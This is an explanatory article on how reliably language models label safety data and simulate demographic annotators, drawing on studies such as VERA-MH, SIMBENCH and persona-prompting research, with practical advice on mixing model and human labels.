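*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Language models played users with different levels of risk in 90 conversations with chatbots. Six clinicians at Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, rated the conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They filled in a form on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. Four language models then filled in the same form.

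| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| One model with itself, over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Four different models with each other | 0.78 |
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 |
| Each model with the clinicians' majority | 0.77 to 0.82 |

GPT-4o agreed with itself across five runs at 0.98 but with the clinicians' majority at only 0.81. It evidently repeated most of its disagreements with the clinicians on every run, so voting over the five runs would not remove them. A project that used 0.98 as the reliability of its labels would be treating one annotator as five. It is fairer to compare agreement between different models with agreement between different people, and here the models did no better than the clinicians.

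The overall figures also obscure how often models make the most dangerous mistakes. GPT-4o gave a milder rating to behaviour that a clinician had marked "high potential for harm" in 4.5% of its comparisons with individual clinicians. But clinicians used that rating only 24% of the time, so GPT-4o was too lenient in about 19% of the cases they rated that way. When the majority of clinicians gave that rating, the four models matched it 77 to 85% of the time.

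These clinicians agreed with each other much more than the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did, although the two studies used different measures. The form probably helped, because it had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had given a crisis resource, instead of broad five-point scales. The clinicians also trained together, received feedback during the study and worked for the same company, so they may share habits that other clinicians don't have.

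### Asking a model to answer as somebody else

For the second job, projects usually rely on *persona prompting*, instructing a model to answer as a member of a particular group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes how a prompt assigns the role from how it describes the group. To assign the role, a project could write "You are a farmer. Is this reply unsafe?" or ask the model to predict what farmers would say. To describe the group, it could use the word "farmer" or instead describe somebody who keeps sheep.

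Any extra words in a prompt can change a model's answer, so a change after adding demographic details doesn't prove that the model has captured that group's view. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* therefore compares demographic personas with placebos, such as an annotator "who lives in house number 5". If the house number changes the labels as much as the demographic details do, the change has little to do with demographics.

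Early results were mixed. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) found that naming an ethnicity in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black participants would find a text, but made no difference to GPT-4's predictions.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) ran a larger test in which 23 open models rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They compared each model's predicted distribution of ratings with the real one in each demographic group, using a score from 0 to 1 based on the Wasserstein distance.

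Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests as chatbots do, were closer to White annotators than to Black annotators by an average of 0.047, about a fifth of a step on the five-point rating scale. Some of this gap comes from the smaller number of Black annotators per text. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found even less bias, with models at most about 5% more likely to agree with one group than another, and the favoured group varied between datasets. Models without a persona therefore aren't neutral, but their bias seems modest on average.

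When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to answer as Black annotators, the models' offensiveness ratings moved 0.074 further from those of real Black annotators. That alone doesn't prove that the persona was a stereotype, because a model that rates too severely in general could move further away even with an accurate persona. Suppose that annotators give a text 2.0 on average, Black annotators give it 2.2, and the model without a persona gives it 2.5. A perfect persona would add the real difference of 0.2 and raise the model's rating to 2.7, which is further from the Black annotators' 2.2 than before.

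It is more informative to compare the shift that a persona causes with the group's real difference from the average. Occhipinti and colleagues report both, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group and task | Real difference | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White annotators, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
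| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The first two personas moved the ratings in the right direction but too far. The third produced a difference that hardly exists among real annotators, and the fourth moved ratings the wrong way. More detailed personas did not solve the problem. Alignment fell most for Black women, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) also warns that adding attributes can reduce agreement with people.

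### Disagreement in the wrong places

Personas can disagree with each other as often as real groups do and still be wrong about nearly everything. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, tested three fairly small models on comments from the Measuring Hate Speech data. They had each model answer as a member of a group, and also had it predict, from that position, how another group would answer. The results for men and women, measured by kappa, include:

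| Source of the labels | Agreement between "men" and "women" | Agreement of "men" with real women |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| Nemo, answering as each group | 0.678 | −0.033 |
| Llama 3.1, answering as each group | 0.258 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3.1, predicting the other group | 0.861 | 0.441 |

For the models, the two columns use different selections of comments, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Piot and Parapar suggest that Nemo's personas may be the best calibrated, because they agree with each other about as much as real groups do. In the last column, however, the male persona matched real women's labels no better than chance, and it agreed with the human majority just as poorly (−0.028).

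Kappa between two personas contains no information about real people. The city dwellers and farmers who labelled eight replies about animals had a cross-group reliability of 0.5. If a model reversed every one of their labels, its personas would have the same cross-group reliability.

Asking Llama to predict the other group's answers worked better. But Llama's agreement with the overall human majority rose from 0.173 to 0.372, almost as much as its agreement with women, so most of the gain seems to come from recognising hate speech better in general. The predictions for men and women also agreed with each other far more than real men and women did. Piot and Parapar warn that this may flatten real differences.

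Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, report that prompted models fail to recover the structure of human disagreement even when they reason step by step. Their alternative, DiADEM, is a neural network trained on human labels. It learns how much weight to give each demographic characteristic, and its training penalises it for predicting too much or too little variation on an item. On DICES, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.75.

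That is a good result, but it depended on data with unusually many ratings per conversation. DiADEM gave the most weight to race and age, although age made almost no difference in DIVE.

### Models do worst where people are most divided

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other judgements. The models had to predict the share of people who chose each answer. If *P* is the real spread, *Q* the prediction and *U* an even split between the options, the score is

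$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance}(P,Q)}{\text{distance}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100, and guessing an even split scores 0. Suppose 80% of people would call a reply unsafe and the model predicts 70%. Its error is 10 points and an even split's is 30, so it scores 67. If 60% of people would call the reply unsafe and the model predicts 80%, it scores −100. (The benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, which avoids extreme scores on evenly split questions.)

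The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Larger models did better, so the much stronger models of late 2026 may score higher. But extra reasoning barely helped, and instruction tuning improved predictions only on questions where people mostly agreed, while worsening them where people were divided. Its effect turned negative at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes/no question. Hu and colleagues explain that this training rewards a model for finding one good answer, so it learns to ignore other answers that many people would give.

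Predictions also got worse when the models simulated a specific group instead of the whole population. The drop was 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious people are. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop should be smaller on ordinary questions. However, a project would most want a persona for questions on which groups differ.

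### When synthetic labels can still help

The alternative to a flawed persona is often two or three human annotators, or outsiders guessing what a group thinks. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) examines when models might represent others' perspectives better than people do, and a simple calculation shows that they can. If 40% of a group would call a reply unsafe, the share who call it unsafe in a random panel of three members will typically be off by 28 percentage points. A persona that is always off by 15 points has a smaller typical error, and a panel needs 11 people to do better.

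The persona's advantage disappears when a project averages over many replies. If different people label each of 200 replies, their random errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 2 points in the group's overall rate. The persona's error remains 15 points if it errs in the same direction every time.

A small sample of human labels can correct this. Suppose that personas mark 30% of 10,000 replies unsafe. In a random sample of 300 of these replies, the personas mark 31% unsafe and real members of the group mark 38%. Adding the 7-point difference to the original 30% gives a corrected estimate of 37% for all 10,000. The correction improves the estimate of the overall rate but doesn't show which replies the personas got wrong.

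Synthetic labels can also fill gaps in training data. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model from several small networks, or "experts". To predict an annotator's rating, the model takes the text and the annotator's identity and demographics, then selects two or three experts to make the estimate. It beat the alternatives for every demographic group on a large toxicity dataset, but not on DICES, where demographics predicted little.

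Some combinations of characteristics had few or no human ratings, so Xu and colleagues tried adding synthetic labels from personas. These matched human labels "moderately well", and the best mix of human and synthetic labels depended on the dataset. A project therefore can't copy a ratio from elsewhere and has to compare mixtures on human labels held out of training. Those held-out labels must include the scarce groups, because otherwise the project can't tell whether the synthetic labels represent them.

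Personas may be most useful when the relevant difference is common knowledge. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a post targeting Canadians. Without information about the annotator, a model estimated the crowd's level of offence at 0.1, when the actual level was 0.43. With the annotator's demographics, it estimated 0.3. When it also reasoned about them, it estimated 0.4 and correctly predicted that this Canadian annotator would be offended. This is only one example, but similar reasoning could help a model predict that farmers would object to a dog running loose near sheep.

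### Dividing the work between models and people

A project should give models the questions that a written rule or a plain fact can settle, such as whether reply A names a drug. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026), in *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations*, found that models' answers correlated strongly with people's on whether a comment insults or humiliates somebody. The models' answers correlated negatively with people's on respect, sentiment and hate speech. A consistent reversal like this may mean that somebody coded a scale backwards, so a project should check the coding before attributing the reversal to the model. Combining the models' answers to the separate questions predicted people's hate speech scores better than asking for one label directly.

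Before the models start labelling, the policy's owner should label a test set with at least 100 clear violations, since 20 would give only a rough idea of how many a model misses. At least two models from different companies can then label the full dataset. Items on which they disagree go to the policy's owner. People should also check a random sample of the items on which the models agree, because the models may share a mistake.

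People should label questions of opinion, above all where groups are likely to differ. If the project still wants personas for the rest, it needs a permanent human sample for comparison. This could be 100 replies, half of them random and half borderline, with 40 ratings each from the groups that matter. Nobody should use this sample to train the models or adjust the prompts. The project should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model, and look for these signs that the range of views has narrowed or become distorted:

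| What to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The model's predicted spread and people's real spread on each reply | The model is nearly certain where people are divided |
| Agreement between personas and agreement between real groups | The personas agree more than the groups do |
| The shift a persona causes and the group's real difference | The shift is much too large or in the wrong direction |
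| A demographic persona and a placebo | Both change the labels by about the same amount |
| The model's misses for each group | It keeps passing replies to which only one group objects |

Running the model more times or with more personas won't fix these problems. If the model keeps passing replies like the one about the loose dog, the project needs to recruit some farmers as annotators.
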